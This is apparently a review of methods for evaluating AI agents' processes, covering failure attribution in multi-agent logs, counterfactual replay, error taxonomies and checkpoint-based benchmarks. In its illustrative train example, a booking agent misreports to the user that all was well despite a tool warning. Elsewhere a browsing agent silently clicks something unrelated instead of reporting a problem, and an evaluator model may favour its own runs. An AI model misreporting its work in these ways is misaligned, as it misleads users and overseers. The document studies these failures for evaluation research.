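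Claude Opus 4.8 generated most of the rubrics and scored the runs. It was also one of the models tested, and had the highest average process score on tasks without images, 0.670, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 0.660. To check whether the scores depended on the judge, Wu and colleagues had models from Google and OpenAI score the same runs, and found an average correlation of 0.81 between judges. This does not rule out favouritism, because a judge could add a few points to every run by its own model and still rank most runs as the other judges do. The leading models' scores are so close that even a small bonus could change their order.

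## Naming the step that caused a failure

A failed run often contains several mistakes, and a developer who wants to fix the agent needs to know which one caused the failure. Zhang and colleagues (2025) call identifying that mistake "failure attribution". Their paper *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* presents Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems, in which several agents share the work on a task. Each run is labeled with the agent at fault and the step at which it made the decisive error.

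The tasks come from GAIA and AssistantBench, a set of web-browsing tasks. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), 126 of the runs are by agent teams that a program assembled, and 58 are by Magentic-One, a team that people designed.

### What makes an error decisive

Let F be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for a run that succeeds. Let fix(run, i, t) be the run that would have followed if agent i had taken a correct action at step t and the system had carried on from there. Then:

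(i, t) is a candidate if F(run) = 1 and F(fix(run, i, t)) = 0

decisive error = the candidate with the smallest t

The log records F(run), but F(fix(run, i, t)) is the outcome of a run that never took place. The definition is therefore counterfactual, because whether a step is decisive depends on what would have happened if the agent had got it right.

Suppose a user asks for the cheapest train on Friday that arrives before noon. One agent searches and another books.

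| Step | Agent | What it did | If only this step had been right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search | Opened Thursday's timetable | The run still fails |
| 2 | Search | Noticed the date and opened Friday's timetable | (no error) |
| 3 | Search | Reported that the cheapest train arrives at 11:30, when the timetable says 12:30 | The run succeeds |
| 4 | Booking | Bought a non-refundable ticket without checking the time | The run succeeds |
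| 5 | Booking | Got a calendar warning that the train arrives after noon, and told the user that all was well | The run still fails |

The decisive error is step 3, because getting either step 3 or step 4 right would have saved the run, and step 3 came first. Step 1 was the first error, but the search agent recovered from it by itself. Step 5 is the most visible error, since a tool's warning contradicts what the agent tells the user, but by then nobody could return the ticket. A judge scored by first-error accuracy, as in AgentProcessBench, would have to name step 1 rather than step 3.

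The last column is true by assumption in an invented run, but for a real run someone has to imagine how it would have continued, or restart it and see.

### How people labelled the logs

Three annotators for Zhang and colleagues spent more than 80 hours on the logs of the 184 runs, or nearly half an hour per run. They first labelled runs separately and marked the labels they were unsure of. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 15% to 30% of the labels were uncertain and that initial disagreement averaged about 20%. The annotators discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

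Annotators can agree on a label that is still doubtful. Ma and colleagues reviewed the 29 GAIA cases among the hand-designed team's runs and judged the labels uncertain in 14 of them, some for more than one reason. In nine cases, the system had made several attempts with different plans, each with its own mistake. In seven, they found no clear error at the labelled step. In five, two agents shared the blame. In one of these, the lead agent told the browsing agent to click a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem.

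### Three ways to automate the search

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model to find the agent and the step:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names both.
- **Step by step:** the model reads the log from the start and, after each step, decides whether the decisive error has just occurred. It stops at the first yes.
- **Halving the log:** the model decides which half contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step remains. A 64-step log takes six decisions.

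These are GPT-4o's results on the 126 runs by program-assembled teams, when the model also had the correct answer to the task:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| All at once | 54.3% | 12.5% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 25.5% |
| Halving the log | 44.1% | 24.0% |

Reading the whole log at once worked best for naming the agent but was worse than chance for naming the step. Miscounting steps was part of the problem. When Ma and colleagues numbered the steps in the log and reminded GPT-4o of the annotators' instructions, its step accuracy on the hand-designed team's runs rose from 6% to 24%. The step-by-step method must decide before it can see whether the agents recover, so in the train example it could easily stop at step 1.

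On the hand-designed team's runs, the best of the three methods originally named the right step 8.8% of the time. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) shows that always naming the last step would have been right 12% of the time.

Results have improved a good deal since. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, which turns the log into a graph of causes before looking for the error, reports these figures:

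| Runs | Right agent | Right step | Best rule that ignores the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program-assembled teams | 76.8% | 52.0% | 16% (always the first step) |
| Hand-designed team | 77.6% | 29.3% | 12% (always the last step) |

Naagarajan and Streif list almost the same step accuracies, 52% and 28%, as the best published by October 2026. These scores are far higher than a step's position alone can explain, so the methods must be using what is in the logs. It is less clear how much higher the scores should go, because a method that scored well on cases with doubtful labels might only have learned the annotators' habits. GPT-5 named the labelled step 53% of the time on the 15 GAIA cases whose labels Ma and colleagues trusted, and 7% of the time on the 14 whose labels they doubted.

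### Labels that nobody has tested

The main objection to these labels is that annotators judge what would have happened in a run that nobody carried out. Later datasets have kept this practice. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) applies the Who&When definition to runs averaging 29 steps in one subset and 120 in the other, and says its annotators "do not need to execute an actual intervention". The annotators also see labels from three language models before choosing their own, which risks the same anchoring as in AgentProcessBench.

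Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that someone reading a finished log cannot tell a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it. They want evaluators to base causal claims on an experiment, restoring the agent to an earlier point, changing only the suspected cause, and letting the agent continue.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran a large experiment of this kind. They took 47 failed runs by a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and restarted the agent many times from points along each run. The share of restarts that succeed estimates the agent's chance of success at that point, V. The damage done at step t is the drop in that chance:

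drop at step t = V(before step t) − V(after step t)

Four OpenAI models read the same runs and tried to name the first mistake in each. At 66% of the steps they named, the agent's chance of success did not drop. Only 7 of their 188 answers picked the step with the largest drop. A human annotator also labelled some of the runs. Shen and colleagues tested 10 of the labelled steps and found no drop in the chance of success at 5 of them.

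Many failures had no single turning point. Two-thirds of the models' labels were for runs in which no single drop accounted for half of the total loss. For such runs, it may be most accurate to assign each step a share of the loss. Shen and colleagues' method can do this, but it needs an average of 331 restarts per run.

However, the 66% does not mean that two-thirds of the labels are wrong by Zhang and colleagues' definition. The models were looking for the first mistake, which may not be the decisive one. Shen and colleagues also compare a step with what the agent usually does at that point, whereas Zhang and colleagues compare it with a correct action. If an agent misreads the timetable at step 3 every time, its chance of success is already zero before that step and cannot drop, even though correcting the step would save the run.

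The measured drop is useful for deciding when to abandon a run and start again. In Shen and colleagues' offline test, restarting at the point their measurements indicated raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the point a model labeled lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points.

### Repairing the run

Another way to test a label is to correct the step and see whether the run succeeds. DoVer, a system by Ma and colleagues, divides a failed log into attempts, one for each new plan, and proposes a faulty step in each. It then rewrites the plan or instruction at that step and reruns the agent system from there, keeping everything that came before. This turned 18% of failed attempts into successes on AssistantBench tasks and 28% on GAIA tasks. DoVer confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the proposed explanations and left the rest undecided.

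Ma and colleagues also found that different repairs could each fix the same failed run. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise accepts that experts may reasonably disagree about which step was at fault, and scores methods against several experts' views. The Who&When definition breaks ties between repairs by choosing the earliest, but a developer may prefer to make the booking agent check arrival times, even though the search agent erred first.

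A rerun can also succeed by luck. If the search agent misreads the timetable only half the time, restarting from step 1 will save about half the runs whatever anyone changes. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, subtract this luck with a placebo, in which the agent repeats its original action and then continues:

causal repair = success rate after the corrected action − success rate after the original action

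They estimate each rate from five continuations. The 62 failures come from a simulated online shop, where agents issue refunds, recall products and record damaged stock. Thirteen models each read a failed run, chose one step and supplied one replacement action. The best, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points, but no two models differed by a statistically significant amount after correction for multiple comparisons. When the researchers picked steps at random and repeated the agent's own action, 27.7% of continuations succeeded, so without this placebo they could have credited a diagnosis with many successes that were due to chance.

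In one run, an agent handling a late delivery failed to send the customer a complete email. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and four or five of five continuations then succeeded, compared with one of five with the original email. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, which raised the number of successes from none to three. Another changed the amount of a refund at step 42, which lowered the number from three to none. A benchmark that accepted only step 43 would mark the repair at step 34 wrong, even though that repair worked more often than not.

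These failures also show why a decisive error need not coincide with a drop in the agent's chances of success. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent tended to repeat. When they replayed the agent's own action at an early checkpoint, it succeeded 3.5% of the time on average. Its chances were already close to zero, yet correcting a single action often let it succeed.

### When replay gives no answer

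Some failed runs contain no step that made failure inevitable. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs by a customer-service agent on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, and looked for the first database change that put the goal out of reach. Only 66 runs (11.1%) had one. In the others, the agent stopped while it could still have completed the task. In their dataset, the label for such a run marks the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end, so always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of runs. The share of failures with a verifiable decisive step ranged from 0% to 87.4% across agents and benchmarks, and they recommend reporting this share for every benchmark.

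Replay can also be inaccurate. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states in an environment where tools sometimes failed at random. The saved files were identical to the originals, but the restored runs diverged from the live ones in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the random-number sequence that determined which calls would fail. Restored copies always agreed with each other, so only a comparison with the live run revealed the error. Shen and colleagues checked each replay against the recording and discarded the 24 of 94 runs they could not reproduce. Replay therefore works best in controlled environments, since it is hard to see how anyone could return a live website or a real customer to an earlier state.

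*Who&When Pro* (2026) creates failures from known errors instead of reconstructing existing failures. Its pipeline replays the beginning of a successful run, inserts one error and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the pipeline keeps only the runs that then fail because of the error, so each label identifies a tested cause. This produced 12,326 failures, far more than people could label by hand. *AgenTracer* (2026) uses inserted faults and replay to train a small model, which beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

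However, inserted errors may differ from the ones agents make on their own. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Who&When Pro that make its labels partly predictable. On another dataset, which mixes inserted and natural errors, a simple classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall. The classifier did better than GPT-4.1 on the inserted errors and worse on the natural ones, so which method ranks higher depends on the proportion of each.

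### Labelling the type of error

Annotators can avoid the counterfactual by recording the kinds of errors in a run without deciding which one caused the failure. *TRAIL*, by Deshpande and colleagues (2025), has categories for reasoning, planning and execution errors, and lets annotators mark every error they find. Naagarajan and Streif counted more than one marked passage in 81.1% of 143 TRAIL runs, with an average of 4.01. A dataset that allows only one label per run would have to omit most of these passages. TRAIL keeps them, but developers cannot tell from its labels alone which error to fix first.

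*ProcBench* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026) defines 11 defects for coding agents. Two annotators independently read each of 200 runs and decided whether each defect was present, and a third person settled disagreements. The table gives the two annotators' agreement before the third person's decisions.

| Category | Defect | What it means | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context management | Ghost context | Outdated material stays in the model's context | 87% | 0.73 |
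| | Oversized rules | Very long instructions burden every step | 84% | 0.68 |
| | Context window thrashing | The agent loads information and drops it before using it | 82% | 0.64 |
| Tool-use efficiency | Duplicate step | The agent repeats a call although nothing has changed | 89% | 0.77 |
| | Tool call chain | The agent circles between the same calls | 83% | 0.66 |
| | Dead step | Nothing later uses the result of a step | 86% | 0.72 |
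| | Long chain | The run keeps growing without consolidating its progress | 88% | 0.75 |
| Workflow architecture | Wrapper workflow | A layer passes work along and adds nothing | 76% | 0.52 |
| | Context coupling | Parts of the system share so much context that their boundaries blur | 78% | 0.55 |
| Tool-ecosystem consistency | Inconsistent tool interface | Similar tools expect or return different formats | 81% | 0.61 |
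| | Weak tool | A suitable tool exists but the model rarely uses it | 74% | 0.47 |

Overall agreement was 83%, with a kappa of 0.65. It was highest for defects visible in a few steps, such as a repeated call, and lowest for those that require a view of how the whole system should work. Even a repeated call needs some judgement, since rerunning the tests after an edit is good practice and does not count as a defect. The automatic detectors from He and colleagues had the same difficulty as the annotators. Their F1 score, which combines the share of defects a detector finds with the share of its reports that are right, was 0.85 for duplicate steps and 0.53 for weak tools.

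Most of the 11 defects concern efficiency or system design, so, like a low ClawTrack score, they do not show that an answer lacked evidence. Long chains and dead steps were most strongly associated with failure, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp's objection applies here too. A hard task can make a run both long and unsuccessful, in which case shortening the run would not help.

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also tests how reliably people can name types of error. The dataset contains 1,000 synthetic runs, 497 of them unsafe. Each unsafe run has one label for the source of the risk, one for how the agent failed and one for the resulting harm. Three graduate students who work on agent safety independently labelled 50 of the unsafe runs, and Li and colleagues compared the students' answers with the dataset's final labels.

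| Label | Number of categories | Average match | Range across annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | 8 | 84.7% | 82–86% |
| How the agent failed | 14 | 67.3% | 60–72% |
| Resulting harm | 10 | 84.7% | 80–88% |

The annotators had the most trouble labeling how the agent failed, and this label comes closest to diagnosing what the agent did wrong. In one run, a user asked an agent to record a positive COVID-19 result. The agent did so, and the tool returned a message that the entry was unverified and conflicted with a negative laboratory result. The dataset's label for this failure is "procedural deviation or inaction", but an annotator could reasonably have chosen another of its categories, "unconfirmed or over-privileged action".

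Li and colleagues report how well each annotator matched the final labels, but not how well the annotators matched each other. On how the agent failed, one annotator matched 35 of the 50 labels and another matched 30, so the two could have both matched the final label on as few as 15 runs. Before release, reviewers corrected 67 of the labels for how the agent failed, about one in seven.

Ambiguous categories only partly explain why the models struggled with the same labels. The best model identified how the agent failed in 16.5% of the unsafe runs, while even the lowest-scoring of the three annotators matched the dataset 60% of the time.

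## Checkpoints along a human solution in Agentic-MME

Step labels and failure labels apply only to the runs that annotators have read. *Agentic-MME* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead scores every agent against one recorded human solution per task. The benchmark has 418 tasks, each with a question about one or more images. Agents get 13 image tools for operations such as cropping, rotating and sharpening. They also get four web tools that search for text, search by image, read pages and download pictures.

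| Level | Tasks | What a solution involves | Checkpoints per task | Human tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 203 | One image operation, such as enlarging a blackboard to read it | 2.89 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 134 | A few steps in a row, such as counting objects in three parts of a room and combining the counts | 4.64 | 2.42 |
| 3 | 81 | Image work and web searches that depend on each other, or an analysis of the whole image | 6.67 | 4.07 |

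Wei and colleagues report over 2,000 checkpoints in total, but the averages in the table imply about 1,750. The same calculation gives 900 tool calls, and they report 899, so the number of tasks at each level does not explain the gap. The larger checkpoint total may count two checks on the same image separately.

### One task, step by step

One level-3 task shows a gas-price board with a "For Sale" sign in the background. The agent has to identify the real estate firm on the sign, then subtract the average U.S. gas price in the firm's founding year from the price of regular gas on the board. The reference trajectory has six steps:

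| Step | Purpose | Operation | Expected finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the firm's name | Crop the "For Sale" sign | Aronov |
| 2 | Confirm the firm's identity | Search by image with Google Lens | Aronov |
| 3 | Find its founding year | Search for the company's history | 1952 |
| 4 | Find the average gas price that year | Search for 1952 U.S. gas prices | $0.27 |
| 5 | Read the price of regular gas | Crop the price board | $2.89 |
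| 6 | Calculate the difference | Subtract $0.27 from $2.89 | $2.62 |

For each step, annotators record its purpose and the tool or code operation. If the step produces a new image, they also save a correct version of that image, with a test question and the expected answer. For the first crop, the question could be which firm's name is on the sign. For each search, they record keywords, web addresses that a person has checked, and the fact the agent should find.

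To write a task, the annotators asked a strong model, such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, to describe an image, and looked for a detail it missed or got wrong. They processed the image until the same model could identify the detail, then wrote a question that depended on it. This makes the answer hard to get at a glance, but it also means the annotator knew where to look before recording the solution.

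### How the scoring works

Alongside accuracy, Wei and colleagues report four measures of process:

- search score: the share of search checkpoints at which the agent's searches returned the expected finding
- tool score: the share of image checkpoints at which the agent called the required image tool at the right step
- evidence score: the share of image checkpoints at which an image the agent produced contains the required evidence
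- Overthink: how many more calls the agent made than the person, relative to the length of the human solution

A judge scores the searches using the annotated step, the expected finding, the agent's queries and a summary of the results. It accepts any reasonable query and does not require the agent to open the annotated web address. This is more flexible than some of the checklist questions Gritta and colleagues wrote, which require one exact address. However, the agent still has to find the fact through a search.

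For the evidence score, the judge answers the annotator's test question using each image the agent produced. The checkpoint passes if any image leads to the expected answer. Wei and colleagues reason that one good crop is enough because every image stays in the agent's context.

This rule favours agents that produce many images, especially when the question has few possible answers. In one level-1 task, the agent must identify which arm a person in a blue hat is raising. If the judge guessed "left" or "right" at random for each of three useless crops, it would be correct at least once 87.5% of the time.

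The formula for Overthink is:

Overthink = max(0, agent calls − human calls) / (human calls + 1)

The reference solution to the gas-price task uses five calls: two crops, one image search and two text searches. An agent that makes 11 calls gets (11 − 5) / (5 + 1) = 1. An agent that makes five or fewer gets 0, even if it skipped something essential.

### How people and a model checked the annotations

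At least two verifiers attempted each task without seeing the reference trajectory. If anyone reached a different answer, the team reviewed the task together, reworded ambiguous questions and discarded tasks they still disagreed on. The verifiers then audited the recorded steps, images and web addresses.

For each task, Wei and colleagues also guided a model such as Gemini 3 Pro through the reference trajectory, giving it the correct image or web text at key steps. They kept the task only if the model then reached the right answer. In a separate test, three people attempted the tasks and averaged 93.8% overall and 82.3% on level 3.

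These checks are good evidence that the recorded route leads to the answer, but not that another competent person would take it. The verifiers solved the task without seeing the reference, so their solutions could have provided that evidence. The human solvers have accuracy scores but no process scores, so it is unclear how many checkpoints a successful person normally passes. If people who answer correctly pass only 60% of the search checkpoints, an agent that passes 60% may be searching as well as they do.

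The audit also missed at least one mistake. In a task about a tiled wall, the reference solution multiplies 71 rows by 99 columns and gets 7,075 instead of 7,029. The final answer is still right because the question uses a rounded figure of 7,000 tiles. An agent that multiplied correctly would get a different number from the annotated one at that step.

### Calling a tool without getting the evidence

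Wei and colleagues tested 11 models in two modes, one where the models wrote Python code to process images and one where they called ready-made image tools. All 11 answered more tasks correctly with the ready-made tools.

The most useful result is the gap between the tool score and the evidence score. Thyme-RL, an open model trained to process images with code, called the right tool at 63.3% of level-1 image checkpoints in code mode but produced the evidence at only 13.0%. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the figures were 66.4% and 9.7%. Models like these often cropped or altered the wrong part of the image, but they would have seemed fairly competent to an evaluator who counted only tool calls.

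An agent can also produce the evidence without needing it. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested Thyme on other image benchmarks and found that 96.0% of the problems it solved with tools could also be solved without them, either by Thyme itself or by a model trained to reason only in text. In one example, the question was what material a glove was made of. The agent wrote code that only displayed the original picture again, and the text-trained model got the answer without tools. As with Zhang and Li's biology tasks, testing whether the tool made a difference requires a second run under different conditions.

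Finding the visual evidence also doesn't guarantee a right answer. With ready-made tools, the largest Qwen3 model in the test had an evidence score of 48.4% on level 3, well above Gemini 3 Pro's 28.8%. But it answered only 10.1% of the tasks correctly, while Gemini answered 33.3% correctly. The Qwen3 model's search score was 8.1%, so it often had the visual clue but failed to find the fact it needed on the web.

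The tool score can also be low for reasons other than faulty reasoning. On level 1 in code mode, GPT-5.2 scored 7.6% for calling the right tool but 21.1% for producing the evidence, so at some checkpoints it apparently got the evidence without passing the tool check. It may have used an operation that the annotators did not expect, or the program that identifies operations in the code may have missed the right one.

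### What a failed search checkpoint means

With ready-made tools, Gemini 3 Pro answered 56.3% of tasks correctly but passed only 29.0% of search checkpoints. The two figures cover different sets of tasks, so the gap does not by itself show that the model often gets the right answer without doing the research. Accuracy covers all 418 tasks, nearly half of which are level-1 tasks that seldom need a search. Every level-1 search score that Wei and colleagues report is a multiple of 1/28, which suggests that those scores come from only 28 checkpoints, or perhaps 14 tasks.

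A comparison by level is fairer:

| Level | Right answers | Search score | Tool score | Evidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.6% | 50.0% | 77.9% | 43.2% |
| 2 | 47.4% | 37.8% | 75.9% | 36.1% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 18.2% | 87.5% | 28.8% |

The level-3 accuracy of 33.3% also appears on the *Agentic-MME* project page, but the paper's abstract gives 23.0%. The lower figure is Gemini's level-3 accuracy in code mode, where its overall accuracy was 49.5%. The abstract combines the overall score from one mode with the level-3 score from the other, which makes the drop on hard tasks look larger than it was.

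Gemini's accuracy is still higher than its search score on level 3. If the search checkpoints are spread evenly across the level-3 tasks, and Gemini passed none of them in its failed runs, then it missed about 45% of them in its successful runs (1 − 18.2 / 33.3). If it passed some in its failed runs, it missed even more in the successful ones. The missed share would be lower if the tasks that need searches were also the ones Gemini most often got wrong.

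A successful run can miss a checkpoint for good or bad reasons. In the gas-price task, an agent that can read "Aronov" clearly has little need to confirm it with an image search. It may also remember that the firm dates from 1952, and then nothing in the trajectory supports the year. If each of the three searches has one checkpoint, an agent that looks up only the gas price passes one of three. It misses one checkpoint by skipping an unnecessary check and another by relying on memory, but only the second miss leaves a gap in the evidence.

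The search score can also fall because of a mistake made before any search. An agent that crops the image badly and misreads the sign may look up the wrong firm, get the wrong year and then find the gas price for that year, failing all three search checkpoints. Someone who saw only the search score might try to improve the agent's queries when the problem was its reading of the image.

Wei and colleagues also sorted failed runs by their main cause, choosing the earliest or most consequential problem in each. For Gemini 3 Pro, averaged over both modes, missing or poor searches accounted for 6.2% of failures. Failing to use an image tool accounted for 31.5%, redundant calls for 27.9%, and images that did not show the evidence for 27.0%. This suggests that many failed search checkpoints resulted from earlier problems with images.

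Models also seem able to answer some of the harder tasks without searching. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, answered 27.2% of level-3 tasks correctly with all its tools and 18.8% with image tools alone. It may have learned the facts it needed in training, or the searches in the reference solution may have been unnecessary. One level-3 task about an ice hockey game includes a search for the colour of the St. Louis Blues' away jerseys, a fact that could easily be in a model's training data.

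The 29.0% is therefore weak evidence that Gemini reasoned badly. The published averages do not show how many missed checkpoints came from valid alternatives, unsupported guesses or earlier mistakes. *DynSTEER* (2026) argues that matching an agent against a single reference path penalises legitimate ways of exploring, and that objection applies here. A milestone for the gas-price task would require evidence that the firm dates from 1952, but not the image search.

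The choice of judge probably explains little of the gap. The main judge, GPT-4o mini, is a small OpenAI model from 2024 and a weak choice for reading small details in images. But when Wei and colleagues had two other models and human experts rescore Gemini 3 Pro's runs, the search score ranged from 28.4% to 29.6% across the three model judges, and the experts gave 28.7%. Scores for the image checkpoints were similarly close.

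But these are overall averages for one model in one mode. Two judges could each pass 29% of checkpoints without passing any of the same ones, and so disagree on 58%. A kappa for individual checkpoints would show whether the judge can be trusted to diagnose a particular run.

### When extra calls are not overthinking

Wei and colleagues did not apply their Overthink formula consistently. The people's solutions averaged 2.15 calls per task. For three models, the published score is simply the agent's average number of calls divided by 2.15. The last column below applies the formula to all six models that used more calls than the human average with ready-made tools:

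| Model | Calls per task | Published Overthink | Overthink by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.98 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 3.31 | 1.54 | 0.37 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.48 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 5.24 | 2.44 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.22 | 3.36 | 1.61 |

Qwen3-VL's published overthinking score is almost twice Gemini's, even though it makes fewer calls. Applying the formula instead gives Qwen3-VL less than half of Gemini's score. GPT-5 mini has the highest score either way.

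The scores also appear to come from average call counts rather than from each task separately. Suppose a person needs one call for the first task and three for the second, while an agent makes three and one. Both average two calls, so the formula gives 0. Scored task by task, the agent gets 1 on the first and 0 on the second, for an average of 0.5. Using averages hides unnecessary calls on one task if the agent makes too few on another. DeepEyesV2, another open model, made 1.98 calls per task in code mode and received a perfect Overthink score, but answered only 22.5% of tasks correctly.

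Even with consistent arithmetic, the human count is a questionable baseline. Wei and colleagues call it minimal, but *DetourBench* (2026) points out that a written solution proves only that a task is solvable, and a shorter route may exist. *DetourBench* avoids this problem by using small artificial environments where a program can search every route and find the shortest, which nobody can do for the open web.

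The human count can also be unfairly low. An annotator who has already found the important detail needs one crop to show it, while an agent may need several to find it. In *DetourBench*, 95 of 99 failed runs on its longer tasks reached the action limit, but only 7.6% of the actions in the failed runs were repeated or invalid. Most of the rest were new and valid, which is consistent with agents having to check several plausible places. Such exploration may be inefficient, but calling it overthinking assumes that the agent should have known where to look.

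### Giving the annotations to models

Wei and colleagues tested whether the annotations were useful by giving them to two models as guidance. One version included the correct images from the reference solution. The other also included the description of each step, with any words that would reveal the answer masked out.

| Guidance | Gemini 3 Flash, all tasks | Gemini 3 Flash, level 3 | Qwen3-VL 235B, all tasks | Qwen3-VL 235B, level 3 |
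|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2% | 27.2% | 42.9% | 19.2% |
| Correct images | 58.4% | 36.3% | 49.4% | 13.8% |
| Correct images and step descriptions | 76.2% | 51.3% | 72.8% | 46.9% |

The step descriptions helped much more than the images alone, which suggests that the models often failed because they could not determine the next step. Correct images even appeared to lower Qwen's score on level 3, though the difference is only about four tasks.

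Wei and colleagues say that the stronger model benefited more, but overall Gemini gained 24 points and Qwen gained 30. Qwen's gain would be even larger if measured from the 34.9% in their main results, which is lower than its starting score here.

This is a sensible test of the annotations, because vague or wrong instructions would be unlikely to help so much. Part of the gain, however, comes from how the tasks were selected, since each had already passed a check that a model could solve it when guided along the same route. The test also shows only that the recorded route is a good one. A plan based on a different successful solution might have helped just as much, and if so, evaluators would have less reason to penalise agents for leaving the reference route.

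In a similar experiment with newer models, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026, *Sci-MMR*) asked questions that required evidence from several figures in scientific papers. Supplying the evidence as statements written by experts raised accuracy by 19.1 to 37.0 points. The paper describes selecting questions through quality filters and expert review, without requiring that a guided model solve them, so the gain is unlikely to come from selecting questions that guided models can solve. Even with the evidence, the best model answered only 69.1% of the hardest questions correctly. Models can therefore fail after they have the right evidence, and a checkpoint that only tests whether they found it would not detect this.

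### The cost of a reference solution

Wei and colleagues spent more than 10 person-hours on each task, including annotation and verification. For 418 tasks, that is at least 4,180 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. This averages roughly 2.4 hours for each of the about 1,750 checkpoints.

That is far more than the nearly half an hour per run that annotators spent on Who&When, but a reference solution can be reused. Testing 11 models in two modes on 418 tasks requires 9,196 runs. Labelling all of them at the Who&When pace would take about 4,000 hours, almost as long as writing the reference solutions. Reference solutions save more time with each new agent tested, but less if someone has to reread the runs to check whether a missed checkpoint was really a mistake.

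## Milestones that allow any route in AgentVidBench

If an evaluation accepted every valid route from the start, nobody would have to reread runs for missed checkpoints. A judge that compares an agent with one person's solution may reward the agent for imitating that solution, and the search scores in Agentic-MME may have this problem. *DynSTEER* reports that most trajectory evaluators rely on a single reference path.

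In *AgentVidBench*, An, Jang and colleagues (2026) start from a human solution and record what evidence an agent needs, but leave open how the agent gets it. The benchmark has 100 multiple-choice questions about 71 videos, which last from 8 seconds to 27 minutes. Each question has 26 options, so guessing succeeds about 4% of the time.

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) had already used milestones to test phone assistants. In one task, a user wants to send a text message while cellular service is off. The assistant must switch the service on, look up the contact and send the message, but it can do the first two in either order. Some of ToolSandbox's milestones name the tool the assistant has to call, but An and colleagues leave tools out of theirs because different video agents have very different tools.

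### The earlier approach in MINERVA

The idea of judging video reasoning against a human explanation comes from *MINERVA* (Nagrani, Menon and colleagues, 2025), which collects 1,515 questions about videos, each with a hand-written account of how to reach the answer. These accounts average 92 words and four timestamps.

Nagrani and colleagues found models that reached correct answers through bad reasoning. One question asked for the sum of the numbers visible on an electrical connector. A model guessed a few digits without reading the numbers, added them up to 8, and chose the correct answer, 348.34, as the closest option.

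People scored the reasoning in 400 model explanations on four criteria, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored the same explanations, both with and without the human account. The table shows the average scores, rescaled to 0–1, and the correlation between Gemini's scores and people's.

| Criterion | People's score | Judge's score without account | Judge's score with account | Correlation without account | Correlation with account |
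|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the right times | 0.440 | 0.711 | 0.434 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Perceiving correctly | 0.625 | 0.684 | 0.484 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Reasoning logically | 0.770 | 0.920 | 0.848 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Including every step | 0.725 | 0.871 | 0.748 | 0.07 | 0.24 |

The judge scored too leniently on all four criteria when it did not have the human account. Adding the account brought its scores much closer to those of human raters on timing but did not improve agreement on logic. The raters also had the accounts and did not need to watch the videos, so some of the agreement may come from the judge and the raters comparing each explanation with the same text.

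Nagrani and colleagues argue that video questions allow fewer routes than mathematics or coding because the answer depends on finding particular moments. Agents do need the same evidence, but they can search for it in different ways and record it in different forms. An and colleagues report that the MINERVA method marked down valid runs because the agents' tools recorded frame numbers instead of minutes and seconds.

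### Turning a note into milestones

Five annotators, all authors on the AgentVidBench paper, wrote the questions and, for each one, a note describing how a person would investigate the video. GPT-5 then turned each note into milestones, with instructions to leave out tool names, timestamps and any details specific to one person's method.

One question asks for the sum of two numbers, one in the model code on a laptop's frame and the other on its screen. The laptop appears in close-up while a particular interviewee speaks. Here is how part of the note becomes milestones:

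| In the note | As a milestone | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Skim the captions that introduce the interviewees until the right name appears | Identify the interviewee who speaks during the laptop scene | Context identification |
| Inspect the laptop screen at 2:13 | Locate the close-up where the screen and the text on the frame are clearly visible | Temporal localization |
| Use the text-recognition tool to read the model code | Read the model code as CF-19 | Text reading |

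An agent can meet these milestones by skimming the video, searching the transcript or examining every frame. For a question about how many handshakes a video shows, the note lists when each one occurs, but the milestones only require the agent to find every possible handshake and confirm that two people clasp hands.

The 100 notes produced 456 milestones of ten types, with three to seven per question. The most common type, with 113 milestones, requires the agent to locate a moment. Another 69 require it to recognise something, 59 to rule something out and 54 to count.

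To check the answers, two reviewers answered each question without seeing the author's answer. Agreement among the three answers was high, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.826. The review still led to seven corrected answers and one replaced question.

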